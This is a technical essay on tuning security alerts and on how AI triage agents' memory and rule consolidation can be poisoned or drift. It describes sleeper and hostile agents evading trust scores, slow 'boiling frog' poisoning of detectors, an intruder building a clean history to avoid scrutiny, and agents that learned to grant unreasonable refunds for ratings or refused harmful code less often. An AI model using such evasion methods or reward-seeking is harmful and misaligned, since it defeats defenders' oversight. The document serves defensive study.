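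A rule can also be too narrow. *Building Resilient Detection Suppressions*, an account of practice at the data company Snowflake, warns that an overly specific suppression fails to cover the harmless behaviour, so the alerts return. If the exclusion for svc-backup includes the backup program's hash, every update to the program will break it. The team could match on the vendor's digital signature and a protected folder instead, as long as it keeps the condition on the destination.

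A signature alone isn't enough to justify a suppression or exclusion. In 2023, attackers put malware into signed updates of 3CX's phone software, and some customers at first mistook the alerts for false positives. Vuksan (2026) uses that breach in *Faster Isn't the Same as Right* to argue that fast AI verdicts need stronger evidence.

Reviewers should also read the logic of the rule, because combined conditions are easy to get wrong. Microsoft gives an example of a Sentinel filter that is supposed to exclude an event only if both the address and the user match. As written, it excludes an event if either one matches. The same mistake for svc-backup would look like this:

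`where Account != "svc-backup" and Destination != "backup01"`

This keeps only events in which both values differ. It hides everything that svc-backup sends to any address, and everything that any account sends to backup01. The correct version is:

`where not(Account == "svc-backup" and Destination == "backup01")`

An agent that writes rules from analysts' comments faces the same difficulty. *Detection-as-Code Rule Tuning Workflow* describes an agent that drafts exclusions and submits them for human review. In the paper's example, an analyst wants to allow one user to run a remote access tool on a certain computer, but asks for an exclusion wherever the hostname is *not* that computer's. Taken literally, this would silence the rule on every other computer. The agent's draft excludes only that user and tool on the named computer, which is probably what the analyst meant.

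### Replaying the rule over past data

A replay runs a proposed rule over stored data to find out what it would have done. LimaCharlie's *Replay* can do this with historical events or events the team supplies. A month of data is a reasonable start, and the reviewer should read the alerts the rule would have hidden, not just count them. If a rule based on 48 closures would have hidden 61 alerts, the reviewer needs to explain the other 13.

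The team should also replay known attacks. Contreras' *TOTAL-REPLAY* describes a tool that sends recorded attack logs into Splunk, a widely used SIEM. But an exclusion that names svc-backup will never match a recorded attack on another company's accounts, so the test would pass however dangerous the exclusion was. Huntress' *The Real Reason You Won't Hand the Work to AI* argues that a check that always passes is not a check. For the test to be able to fail, the team has to copy the attack records and substitute its own values: the svc-backup account, its usual server, the genuine backup program and several destinations.

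| Test transfer | Should the rule still alert? |
|---|---|
| svc-backup, usual server and program, company backup server | No |
| The same, but to an outside address | Yes |
| svc-backup from an employee's laptop | Yes |
| svc-backup with a different program that has the same filename | Yes |
| Another account to the company backup server | Yes |

The first row checks that the exclusion removes the noise, and the other four check that it removes nothing else. Thread's instructions for AI agents that handle IT support ask for both checks after any tuning. The agent may only recommend changes. If it recommends suppressing a type of alert that has exposed real attacks at a client before, it must name another control that makes up for the loss.

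### Recording without hiding, and naming an owner

After the replay, the rule should run in a record-only mode that marks the alerts it would have hidden but leaves them in the queue. In Sentinel, a team could do this with an automation rule that tags matching incidents instead of closing them. Elastic's snooze is less precise because it pauses notifications for the whole detection rule, not just for the alerts the exclusion would match.

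A month in this mode will show whether the rule matches more than its author intended, but it won't rule out rare attacks. If there are about 50 more alerts that month and none is malicious, the statistical upper limit on the share of malicious alerts is again about 6%.

Every suppression rule also needs a named owner who reviews a sample of what it hides and decides when to withdraw it, preferably by a fixed expiry date. *The Exclusion Ratchet* observes that someone adds an exclusion when the noise appears, but removing it is nobody's job. One SigmaHQ detection rule watches for programs that load a Windows component used by both backup software and ransomware. Its maintainers excluded everything in the Program Files folders and left a comment asking users to replace the folder with the exact applications they run. Teams that copy the rule keep the broad exclusion unless someone acts on the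 comment.

The owner has to approve changes to lists as well as to rules. In 503 of the 1,642 changes in which SigmaHQ's maintainers added exclusions, they only added a value to an existing list, which leaves the rule's structure unchanged. Microsoft recommends keeping exceptions in a separate watchlist so that analysts can add to it without editing the rule. An approval process that covers only rule edits would miss an attacker's address being added to that watchlist.

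Companies that run security for many clients need an additional check before they copy a rule from one client to another. Secureworks' *Detection Suppression* describes global rules, which apply to all its customers and which staff commonly create during floods of detections. An address that is harmless for one client may be unknown to the rest, so each client's team should confirm the reason for the rule again.

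### Weighing automatic tuning

The argument for automatic tuning is that unread alerts also cause missed attacks, as *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) points out. Cohen (2026), in *The cost of false positives in DSPM*, cites a 2025 SANS survey in which 73% of respondents named false positives as their top challenge.

Tuning can remove many false positives. Straka reports in *The key of AI* that early customers of Red Canary's feature had up to 80% fewer false positives in detections about user identities. That is the vendor's figure for its best results, and Straka gives no count of real threats that the agent suppressed.

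In the flood example, three analysts could properly examine 144 of 400 alerts a day. If two of the 400 were real attacks and the analysts chose alerts at random, they would open an average of 0.72 attacks. An exclusion that removed 256 alerts would let them open all 144 that remained. Even if it wrongly hid one of the two attacks, they would still open the other, which is more than they would find on average that day without the exclusion.

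This changes when an attack repeats. Analysts who have a 36% chance of opening the alert for each night's transfer have about a 96% chance of opening at least one within a week (1 − 0.64⁷ ≈ 0.96). If an exclusion covers the transfer, that chance is zero for as long as the exclusion lasts. An attacker can plan around an exclusion because it makes analysts miss the same alert every time, while overload makes them miss different alerts each day.

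Groups of alerts that look harmless can also contain security risks that are not attacks. The Hacker News classed 5.8% of the alerts about employees' AI tools as genuine security risks, although almost none were attacks. An agent that suppressed the whole group would hide about 4,200 such risks.

An agent can reasonably find noisy rules, draft narrow suppressions and run the replays by itself. It could also apply a suppression without approval if the suppression keeps every alert on record, expires soon and depends only on fields that an attacker can't write. A person should approve every exclusion, and any suppression that trusts an outside address or covers alerts that have exposed real attacks before.

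Teams should also judge the agent by more than the noise it removes. *Detection-as-Code Rule Tuning Workflow* proposes tracking the drop in false positives, the number of rules tuned per week, the share tuned automatically and how often someone reverses a change. None of these directly measures missed attacks. Teams could also track the share of replayed attacks that still raise an alert, and stop automatic tuning if that share falls.

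## Judging how far a clean history should lower suspicion

A history can mislead an agent even when every entry in it is true. Suppose the intruder who controls svc-backup sends only public brochures to an outside address every night for several weeks. The agent investigates each alert, finds nothing sensitive and stores a note that the transfer was harmless. A filter that looks for instructions in the notes finds none, and a reviewer who compares the notes with the telemetry confirms them. When the intruder sends customer records instead, the agent finds weeks of notes about harmless transfers to the same address and closes the case.

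The same approach works with a domain or a host. An attacker could register a domain and send staff an ordinary newsletter from it for three months before sending malware. An intruder who takes over an account with years of honest use doesn't have to wait. The attacker also doesn't need large bursts of harmless alerts, because one event a night is enough to build a record for a single account.

### How quickly an account earns trust

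The simplest model of earned trust assumes that an account has a fixed but unknown chance of behaving harmlessly each time. Before the first observation, the model treats every value from 0% to 100% as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After n harmless observations and no harmful ones, the estimated chance that the next event is harmless is:

trust = (n + 1)/(n + 2)

Trust starts at 50% and reaches 90% after 8 observations and 95% (19/20) after 18. If the agent stops investigating at 95%, the intruder needs 18 quiet nights. Even without an attacker, 18 harmless cases are weak evidence, because by the formula for judging exclusions they are still consistent with a malicious share of up to 15%.

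As with exclusions, the bigger problem is that the chance isn't fixed. The intruder decides each night how svc-backup behaves, so a clean history rules out impatient attackers but is very weak evidence against patient ones. Suppose intruders control 10 of a company's 1,000 accounts. They attack with nine of them within a month, and the company removes those nine, but the tenth stays quiet. The share of hostile accounts falls from 1% to about 0.1%, or 1 in 991. Another quiet year leaves the share at 1 in 991, although the formula keeps raising the account's trust.

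### Making trust harder to earn

One way designers can make the attack harder is to give older observations less weight. If each observation loses half its weight every 30 days, an account with one transfer a night needs 23 nights to reach 95% instead of 18. With a half-life of seven days, it never gets past 92%, but neither does an honest account with the same activity, and an attacker can still pass 95% by making two transfers a night. Old offences also lose weight, so with the 30-day half-life, a harmful event from 60 days ago has only a quarter of its original weight.

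Another option is to count bad events more heavily than good ones. With g good events, b bad ones and a weight of w on each bad event, the formula becomes:

trust = (g + 1)/(g + wb + 2)

If w is 10, one bad event after 18 good ones cuts trust from 95% to 63%, and the account needs 208 good events in all to get back to 95%. With equal weights, trust would fall only to 90% and the account would need 37. The heavier weight limits an attacker who has already been caught once, but it doesn't affect the intruder in svc-backup, who does nothing wrong before the theft.

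The most useful change is to give little or no credit for events the attacker can produce with no effort. If a harmless transfer counts as a tenth of an observation, the attacker needs 180 of them to reach 95%. A script can make 180 transfers in an evening, so the score also needs a daily limit. With a limit of a tenth of an observation a day, reaching 95% takes about six months. A stricter version gives credit only when something outside the attacker's control confirms the event, such as a change request from the account's owner, so quiet nights don't add to the score.

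| Scoring rule | Harmless transfers needed for 95% trust | How an attacker gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| All observations count equally | 18 | Waits 18 nights |
| Weight halves every 30 days | 23, at one a night | Makes several transfers a night |
| A bad event counts ten times | 18, or 208 after one bad event | Does nothing bad before the attack |
| A cheap event counts a tenth | 180 | Automates the transfers, unless there is a daily limit |
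| Only confirmed events count | No number of unconfirmed transfers is enough | Forges the confirmation or deceives whoever gives it |

### A trust score tested against a sleeper agent

*SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a memory system that several AI agents can share on one computer. The system scores each agent's trustworthiness and blocks an agent from writing or deleting entries if its score falls below 0.3. The score is α/(α + β), where good behaviour raises α and bad behaviour raises β. Agents start with α = 2 and β = 1, which gives a score of 0.667.

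Bhardwaj simulated ten agents that each performed 200 operations. When all ten behaved well, their final scores averaged 0.945. An agent that poisoned the memory finished with a score of 0.048. A "sleeper" agent worked normally for 100 operations, then began storing content that contradicted existing entries. Its score fell from 0.902 to 0.249, which is low enough to trigger a block.

The sleeper took longer to cross the threshold because of its good reputation, but Bhardwaj doesn't report how many false entries it stored before then. If every false write raised β by the same amount, the published scores imply that the sleeper stored about three quarters of the 100 before crossing. That estimate is rough, because the scores from the other scenarios don't quite fit fixed weights.

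The paper also describes a different rule from the one used in the test. Under this second rule, agents start with a score of 1.0, and each good or bad signal changes it by a small amount that shrinks as the history grows. If each false write brought the largest single penalty, an agent with 100 normal operations behind it could make more than 50 false writes before being blocked.

The scheme scores whoever writes the entries. In a SOC, that would mostly be the security agent, which would deserve a high score for accurately recording svc-backup's harmless transfers, so a team would have to score svc-backup instead. The sleeper was also exposed because it repeatedly contradicted stored facts, but an intruder may need only one large theft.

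*DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar score for groups of agents that write code together, and penalizes bad events heavily. In one run of 100 turns, a hostile agent mixed attacks with normal work. Its score dropped sharply after attacks at turns 7 and 34 but partly recovered each time, and the software isolated it only at turn 69. That delay might be acceptable if other checks block the individual attacks, but not if the first attack can succeed in doing serious harm, such as copying the customer database.

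### Slow poisoning of learned baselines

Researchers studied patient attacks on anomaly detectors long before agents had memory. These detectors learn a baseline of normal activity and flag departures from it. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) examined a detector that used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the main patterns in how traffic on different network links rises and falls together. The detector raised an alarm when too much traffic didn't fit those patterns. Each week it relearned them from the previous week's traffic, after discarding anything it had flagged.

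Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, describes the experiments in full. The attacker prepared for a denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms a target with traffic, by sending gradually increasing amounts of junk traffic along the same route for weeks. Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of attacks. When the junk raised traffic on the affected links by 5% a week, the detector missed 50% after three weeks. To reach 50% in a single week, the attacker would have had to raise traffic by about 18%. Nelson calls the slow version a "boiling frog" attack, after the folk tale of the frog that doesn't notice the water heating up.

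Nelson ran the multi-week tests on simulated traffic. Traffic on the real network, a US research backbone called Abilene, changed so much from week to week that the detector often worked badly even without an attacker. The attack was probably easier to detect in the simulation, since an attacker's slow changes are harder to pick out when normal traffic is also changing.

The researchers' defence, ANTIDOTE, measures variation with medians, which a few extreme values can't distort much. When the junk grew by 1% or 2% a week, ANTIDOTE missed fewer than 20% of attacks after ten weeks, while the original detector missed more than half at 2%. Against faster growth, ANTIDOTE's misses peaked after a few weeks and then declined as it discarded more of the junk. But medians help only while most of the data is legitimate. The intruder may be responsible for every transfer svc-backup has made to the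 outside address, in which case the intruder also controls the median.

How much effort an attacker needs also depends on how the detector discards old observations. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) analyses a detector that keeps the average of past observations and flags anything further than a set distance from it. The attacker sends events just inside that limit, and each one moves the average slightly towards the planned attack.

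If the detector keeps all its past observations, each new event moves the average less than the one before, so the number of events an attacker needs grows exponentially with the distance the average must move. If the detector keeps only a fixed number of observations, the number of events needed grows linearly. For a detector that starts with 1,000 observations and then receives data only from the attacker, moving the average by 5r takes about 147,000 events if it keeps everything, but about 5,000 if it keeps only 1,000 observations. Discarding old observations lets a detector follow real changes, but it also lets an attacker mislead it with far fewer events. Kloft and Laskov also show that capping the attacker's share of the data can strictly limit how far the average moves.

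Later results are less alarming for some detectors. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) found that attackers could poison neural networks that keep retraining on data from industrial plants, but that these networks resisted poisoning better than models in other fields. According to *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026), researchers have studied such training-time attacks much less than attempts to evade a trained detector.

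There is even less evidence on poisoning baselines of users' behaviour. *HBEE* (2026) simulates a patient insider monitored by software that scores how unusual each person's behaviour is, but the insider can't manipulate the scores, so the simulation doesn't test baseline poisoning. No one seems to have published a test of slow poisoning against a security agent's memory. The results from network detectors make it plausible that the attack would work, but they can't be used to predict how many weeks it would take.

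An intruder may also be present before a detector starts learning what is normal. *How Far Should We Need to Go* (2026) describes an attacker who had broken into a computer before anyone installed a detector, so the training data included the attacker's activity. Most of the detectors it compared couldn't distinguish the theft of information from normal behaviour. *ProvAgent* (2026), which uses several agents to investigate attacks, assumes a clean period for learning each identity's behaviour and acknowledges that such a period is hard to guarantee when a team already suspects a compromise.

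An agent can tell an attacker's slow changes from ordinary ones by checking what else has changed. *Feature-Context Consistency* (2026) compares two detectors on network data. The one that used context caught all four simulated attacks and raised no alarms on natural drift, while the one that ignored context missed all four and raised false alarms on the drift. If svc-backup's nightly volume grows by 5% a week, the agent can check whether the data it backs up has grown too. It should also compare the volume with an older figure, such as one from three months ago, because 5% growth is easy to miss from one week to the next but adds up to 89% over 13 weeks.

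### What a history can justify

A history should lower suspicion only of the action it records. Months of backups to the company's own server are good evidence that tonight's backup to that server is routine, but they are not evidence about svc-backup's first transfer outside the company. The agent should therefore store what it observed, such as "svc-backup sent 180 to 220 GB to backup01 on each of 170 nights", rather than a verdict such as "svc-backup is trustworthy". When a new alert differs in destination, program, volume or type of data, the agent should treat the changed part as having no history. In the brochure example, the type of data changed. If the transfers had been encrypted, the agent could not have known what they contained, so the earlier nights would not have been evidence that the contents were harmless.

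Some actions, such as sending customer records outside the company, granting administrator rights or switching off logging, can do serious damage the first time. The agent should judge these on current evidence, however clean the history. For an outside transfer, it should find out what the files are, who owns the destination and who approved the transfer.

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested a comparable arrangement in a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure. Fixed rules sent the alerts with the highest risk scores straight to analysts, and a language model could close only some of the others. Over three runs, the system caught 61% of attacks with 5.8 false positives a day, and 80% of the attacks it detected reached analysts regardless of the model's output. The model wrongly dismissed none of the other detected attacks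 in those runs, but it dismissed four in three further runs.

Canale's risk score gives a signal less weight the more often its detection rule fires. In the recommended version, a rule that fires ten times a day counts half as much as it otherwise would. Many harmless alerts from the same rule could therefore lower the score of a real attack, so a team should list its high-impact actions by name instead of relying on a score that past alerts can lower.

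An account's history reflects the behavior of whoever controlled it at the time, so it should stop counting when control may have changed. A new owner, a new address behind a hostname or domain, a password reset and a sign-in from an unfamiliar machine are all reasons to reset the score to "unknown", not to "trusted". In Li and colleagues' system, an agent that replaces an isolated one reaches a trust score of about 0.95 almost immediately. That is reasonable for a clean copy that the system created itself, but not for an account after a password reset.

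If the company changes svc-backup's password every 30 days, a full reset each time would leave the agent with very little history. The team can keep the history if the new password is confirmed by a change record that the account can't write. An intruder who logs in from svc-backup's usual server with a stolen password triggers no reset, so resets can't replace the checks on new and high-impact actions.

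### What it costs to ignore history

An agent that ignored history would be immune to this attack, but it would bring back the false alarms that memory is supposed to remove. Li and colleagues compared their trust score with a zero-trust policy that isolated an agent after a single failed check. The zero-trust policy stopped 94.8% of attacks, compared with 92.4% for the trust score. But it also wrongly flagged 15.3% of harmless tasks, compared with 2.2%, and agents completed 66.5% of their tasks, compared with 84.9%.

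In Canale's simulation, one set of detection rules caught 69% of attacks and produced 4,310 false positives a day. The software then learned which rules fired on harmless activity for each account or machine and suppressed those alerts. With this history, the rules produced only 62 false positives a day but caught 60% of attacks. If analysts could handle only ten false positives a day, the rules with history would catch 52% of attacks, and the original rules would catch none. The software learned its exceptions from benign activity, so it could miss more attacks if an attacker had shaped the history.

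History can also raise suspicion. Canale's other detectors missed thefts that showed up only as unusually large reads in a single log. A baseline for each user, database table and hour of the day caught 29 of these 39 thefts. An agent without history would have no normal volume to compare those reads with.

Narrow rules keep most of these benefits. Suppose a company has 200 service accounts that each trigger one transfer alert a night, or 6,000 a month. Of these, 12 involve a first transfer to an outside address. At 10 minutes each, investigating every alert from scratch would take 1,000 hours a month, while investigating only those 12 would take two. The intruder can still use svc-backup to copy data to backup01 without raising suspicion, but getting the data out of the company takes another transfer, and the agent has no history that would lower its suspicion of that one.

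## Controlling how past cases are condensed into general rules

If an agent turns a few false closures about one account into a rule about all service accounts, it starts dismissing alerts that have nothing to do with the attacker.

Teams still have good reason to want such rules, because an agent can't reread thousands of old cases for every alert, and a case about one machine is little help with a new one. One sentence about how vulnerability scanners behave can replace fifty closed cases and also cover a newly installed scanner.

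### How three closures become a rule

Suppose svc-backup sends company data to the attacker's address on three nights. Analysts read the false claim about an approved contract and close all three alerts as benign. Another service account, svc-dbcopy, copies databases to the company's own server, backup01, every night, and analysts correctly close those alerts too. Products differ in the details, but consolidation usually goes through these steps:

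| Step | What the software does | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Select cases | Collects recent closures on one type of alert | Three false closures on svc-backup and 27 correct ones on svc-dbcopy |
| Extract lessons | Has a model write down why the alerts were harmless | "svc-backup's transfers to the contractor's address are approved" and "svc-dbcopy's copies to backup01 are approved" |
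| Merge | Combines lessons that look alike | "svc-backup and svc-dbcopy make approved transfers at night" |
| Drop details | Shortens the result so that it covers more cases | "Night-time transfers by service accounts are routine" |
| Apply | Gives the agent the rule when a similar alert arrives | The agent dismisses night-time transfers by any service account |

Merging the lessons causes the worst damage because it keeps only what they have in common, here the time of day and the type of account. It drops the two destinations because they differ, although the destination is the one detail that would expose the theft.

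Suppose the company's other service accounts trigger 400 night-time transfer alerts a month. The attacker has never used them, and nearly all of the transfers are harmless, so the rule appears to work well. But if an intruder later takes over one of those accounts, the agent will dismiss the first theft without any preparation by the intruder. An exclusion would stop the alerts from firing, but with this rule they still fire and the agent closes them.

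The correct closures also make the rule harder to question. A reviewer who opens three of the 30 supporting cases at random has a 72% chance of finding only genuine ones.

The error grows if the agent stores its own dismissals as new cases. By the formula used earlier for exclusions, three benign closures are consistent with a malicious share of up to 63%. After a month of automatic dismissals there are 403 closures, which would lower that limit to 0.7% if they were independent observations, but nobody has examined any of the added transfers.

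### How agents copy old answers

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly stored cases shape new answers. They tested an agent that queries medical records, one that plans a car's path, and one that identifies attacks in the traffic of internet-connected devices. All three mainly used GPT-4o-mini. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's answer resembled the stored answer, whether or not the stored answer was right.

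To check whether wrong answers were causing the harm, the researchers replaced the driving agent's retrieved answers with correct ones and changed nothing else. The agent immediately did better. When it stored every result, or let a language model decide which to keep, the performance gap between the original and corrected versions widened as it worked through more tasks.

They also compared four policies for adding cases to memory:

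| What the agent adds to memory | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% correct | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every result | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Results that a language model accepts | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Results that match the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The network agent is the closest to alert triage, but its results are the weakest evidence. With 1,200 test cases, chance could easily explain the differences between its first three rows. The other two agents benefited much more clearly from strict selection. However, strict selection relied on known answers, which a SOC rarely has when it closes a case.

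A single stored success can also change an agent's behaviour abruptly. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 rounds of customer service by an agent with memory. Its answers to a fixed set of test requests stayed about equally safe until round 60, when they became much less safe. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. A security agent could learn from a wrong benign verdict in the same way if an analyst accepts the verdict with one click.

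In another experiment by Shao and colleagues, a coding agent spent three rounds summarising strategies from ordinary programming tasks. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this, but only 54.4% with the summaries in its context, even though no attacker was involved. The strategies were about completing tasks, and the researchers suspect that the agent relied on them without enough critical reflection. Telling it to treat memories as references and make its own decision raised refusals to 66.9%. That instruction is easy to add to any security agent's prompt, but it recovered less than a third of the loss.

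These figures show that ordinary experience can make an agent less cautious. They don't predict how many attacks a triage agent would miss, because refusing to write malware is a different task from escalating an alert.

### Intezer's Org Brain

Org Brain, which the security company Intezer launched in July 2026, applies consolidation to live alerts. *Loop engineering comes to the SOC* (Tevet, 2026) describes Org Brain's memory as having two parts. Procedural memory, which Intezer calls "muscle memory", holds how the team works, such as which query an analyst runs after a suspicious login. Organisational memory, or "self-awareness", holds facts about users, machines and the structure of the company's data.

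Org Brain can start with years of old tickets, including cases that analysts closed without taking action. During an investigation, it fetches current information from connected systems. Afterwards, a separate, more capable model reviews the agent's findings and the analysts' corrections, and the software writes the conclusions to memory.

Tevet, Intezer's chief executive, describes the safeguards in MSSP Alert's *Intezer’s Org Brain brings continuous learning to the SOC*. The software compares new information with what it has already stored, checks for contradictions and flags weakly supported conclusions, so one bad verdict shouldn't automatically become a lasting lesson. Analysts can inspect and override what the system has learned, and their instructions always take precedence.

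These checks should stop many isolated mistakes, but the three svc-backup closures might pass them because they are consistent with each other and memory contains no record that the address is hostile. Looking up the destination's owner would expose the theft, but the agent might skip that step if its procedural memory lists the alert as routine. Tevet's examples of procedural knowledge include a detection that analysts close on sight because it has been benign four hundred times in a row.

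The override works only if somebody notices the false rule. Intezer says that fewer than 2% of the alerts on its platform need human review, and it estimates internally that Org Brain could bring this close to 1%. At 2%, a person would see eight of the 400 monthly service account alerts, and at 1% they would see four. The real number would probably be lower, because the rule makes these alerts look like easy cases.

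Good evidence supports using a separate reviewer. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* tested several ways of checking verdicts on 1,247 alerts from a recorded attack scenario. An agent that reviewed its own verdict in the same context corrected 16 mistakes but made 79 correct verdicts wrong. An agent that asked itself checking questions corrected 25 mistakes but made 132 correct verdicts wrong. In the paper's own design, one agent argues against the proposed verdict and a separate judge decides. The judge corrected 31 mistakes without making any correct verdicts wrong.

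That judge could also send the agent back to get missing evidence. Intezer doesn't say whether its reviewer can do the same. A reviewer that sees only the finished case would read the same false claim that deceived the analysts.

In July, Intezer said it would publish figures on accuracy, investigation time and missed threats only after more customers had used Org Brain for long enough. None seem to have appeared since. *Intezer revenue triples as enterprise AI security expands* (Sugue, 2026) reported in October that the company's revenue had tripled in the first half of the year, but that was before Org Brain launched, and revenue doesn't measure accuracy.

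### What models lose when they write rules

Consolidation can damage correct experience as well as spread false beliefs. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, gave GPT-5.4 the correct solutions to 19 abstract puzzles it could already solve without memory, and had it update a set of written lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds of updates, it solved only 52.6% of the same puzzles. When it wrote the lessons from all the solutions in one pass, it still solved every puzzle.

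Newer models that managed their own memory did better, but their gains also faded. GPT-5.5 solved 78% of a larger set of puzzles without memory. With memory, it reached 80% at its best but fell to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%, still above its starting score.

Zhang and colleagues found three causes. Models group cases that don't belong together, drop the conditions under which a lesson holds, and fit their lessons too closely to near-identical examples. All three could affect svc-backup. The software could group transfers to an outside address with transfers to backup01, drop the destination from the lesson, and learn from three nearly identical alerts.

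In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) manually reviewed memory updates by two models working on household, customer service and shopping tasks. Depending on the model, task and type of memory, 19.5% to 35.1% of the updates had lost a condition or become more certain than the evidence allowed. In one example, an observation that the agent should go back before starting a new search became an instruction to always go back from a results page. Generalizing from "svc-backup's transfers" to "transfers by service accounts" is the same kind of mistake.

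Between 24.6% and 53.2% of the updates misidentified why an attempt had failed. These agents learned only from failures, and nobody told them what had gone wrong. A security agent that receives written reasons from analysts should make fewer such mistakes. Zhao and colleagues also tried keeping only the lessons that people had verified as correct. This helped agents when they repeated the original tasks, but in four of five set-ups they did no better on new tasks than agents without lessons. A team should therefore check whether a correct rule improves triage before adding it.

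Most of these experiments used tasks in which software can check whether the agent succeeded. The types of error should carry over to triage, because similar models would write the rules from similar records, but the percentages probably won't. A missed theft can look like a correct benign closure, so mistakes in triage can last longer than mistakes in shopping or coding tasks. But a SOC may need only a few dozen rules for each type of alert, few enough for people to read them all.

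### Keeping the source cases linked

Every rule should list the closures it is based on, and the agent should keep those cases in their original form. If an analyst later discovers that the three svc-backup closures were false, the team can find every rule that used them. When software merges two rules, the new rule should include both lists. A model's summary of the evidence can't replace the lists and original cases, because it may omit the destination.

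Keeping the original cases also lets the software rewrite a rule from them instead of repeatedly editing an old version. In Zhang and colleagues' puzzle test, the first method solved all of the puzzles and the second solved about half. They recommend treating the original cases as evidence in their own right and consolidating them into rules only at chosen points, not after every task.

*Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with editing. Its agent completed 64.2% of a set of web tasks without memory, but only 54.6% when it could repeatedly rewrite and merge old lessons. When it could only add new lessons and delete old ones, leaving the rest unchanged, it completed 72.9%. Limiting the agent to adding and deleting also gives a SOC a clearer record of changes, because each version of a rule stays intact until another replaces it.

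### Counting independent cases

As with floods and exclusions, repeats from one source should count once, so the three svc-backup closures are one observation. Two accounts with different owners, each confirmed by its own change record, count as two observations.

It is hard to tell from a count alone whether closures are independent, because five analysts may all have read the same false note in an earlier case. The software should therefore compare the evidence the closures cite, and count closures that rely on the same document, log string or earlier case as one.

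Counting this way also shows how little support most general rules have. To conclude by counting alone that at most 5% of service accounts have malicious transfers, a team would need to confirm that 59 randomly chosen accounts are harmless. A company with only 20 service accounts can't do that, so it needs either a reason that applies to all of them, such as a backup policy that lists the approved accounts and servers, or separate rules for the accounts it has checked.

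Comparing cases also produces better lessons than summarising them one by one. Song and colleagues had an agent attempt each web task eight times. The agent succeeded on 61.3% of later tasks using lessons from separate summaries of the attempts, and on 70.1% using lessons from comparing them. The two kinds of lesson may have differed in number and length, so comparing the attempts may not explain the whole gain. A SOC can't repeat an intrusion eight times, but it can compare benign transfers with confirmed thefts. A model given both is more likely to identify the destination as relevant.

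### Stating the limits and testing just outside them

A usable rule includes its limits, as in "Night-time transfers by svc-dbcopy to backup01, using the usual backup program, are routine. This does not cover other accounts, destinations or programs." The software should store the account, destination and program in separate fields, because a model that rewrites a paragraph can silently drop one of them. The software can then reject any merged rule that leaves blank a field the source lessons had filled in.

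Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, built a system that tries to prove each lesson wrong before storing it. A lesson has to state when it applies, what the agent should do differently, what should happen as a result and how to check that. The system then applies the lesson temporarily and runs three sets of tests:

- **Target cases:** eight cases that the lesson should help with.
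- **Near misses:** 16 cases designed to reveal whether the lesson applies too widely.
- **Earlier successes:** 16 cases that the agent already handles correctly and should continue to handle correctly.

If a lesson helps but fails in a clearly separate group of cases, the system narrows the lesson's conditions once and tests it again. It rejects other lessons that fail the tests. In one run, the system accepted 104 of 380 proposed lessons. It rejected another 101 that helped enough on the target cases; these failed on about 23% of the near misses. A team that tested only whether a rule reduced false alarms would probably have accepted them. Without the near-miss tests, the share of accepted updates that did harm rose from 3.6% to 10.6%.

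For the svc-dbcopy rule, the near misses can be altered transfers like those used to test an exclusion, including one from a new account, svc-dbcopy2. The earlier successes should include real attacks that the agent already escalates, such as a past theft through another service account.

Sixteen near misses are the minimum for testing a rule, because a rule that passes all of them could still fail on up to 17% of similar cases. A SOC also needs tests with known answers. Tang and colleagues used only tests whose results software could check. When they let a language model judge the lessons instead, success on one set of web tasks fell from 39.8% to 36.7%.

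Chen and colleagues tested a related safeguard on alerts from a real SOC. Their software accepts new triage instructions only if the agent escalates every threat among 100 past alerts when following them. If no version passes, the alerts go to people. On later alerts, the agent using the accepted instructions still caught every threat in three of four alert types. In the fourth, it caught 80.7%, compared with 49% to 58% for competing methods that also revise their own instructions.

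This is the most relevant evidence for a SOC, and it supports testing rules before use. But some of the sets contained few threats, including one with only eight among the 100 alerts, where a perfect score was still consistent with a true miss rate of up to 31% for such threats.

Another weakness is that the labels came from analysts' decisions. If analysts had labelled the svc-backup thefts benign, the software would try to revise the instructions until the agent closed those cases. These tests therefore need independently confirmed attacks, as tests of single lessons do.

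### Keeping the agent's verdicts out of the evidence

The agent's own dismissals and analysts' one-click acceptances shouldn't count as support for a rule, just as they shouldn't count as feedback. Otherwise the rule gains support every time the agent applies it. Training a model on these closures creates the same problem but leaves no rule that people can read. The software should record who decided each case and which rules the agent used, so that these closures can be excluded.

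The agent's verdicts are unreliable evidence even when no rule has influenced them. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* found that agents often closed an alert because a search returned nothing. When searches for surrounding activity came back empty, four of the five approaches it studied dismissed at least 88% of the real attacks. An empty search may only mean that the agent looked in the wrong place. If the software then adds the case to memory as a benign transfer, the failed search becomes evidence that such transfers are safe.

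Song and colleagues saw something similar in web tasks, where an agent could answer "none" after an incomplete search and the benchmark would sometimes mark the answer correct. Their system therefore has a judge examine the reasoning as well as the outcome. Replacing this judge with simple success labels lowered success by 1.8% to 8.5%, depending on the website.

An agent's own verdicts can also mislead software that cleans up its memory. Xiong and colleagues deleted stored cases that had led to poor answers. When a language model judged the answers, the network agent's accuracy fell from 60.7% to 53.1%. When they judged the answers against the known ones instead, it rose from 63.3% to 67.7%. Such a clean-up could keep a false rule, because the agent counts every dismissal as a success, and could delete a true warning that led to a few false alarms.

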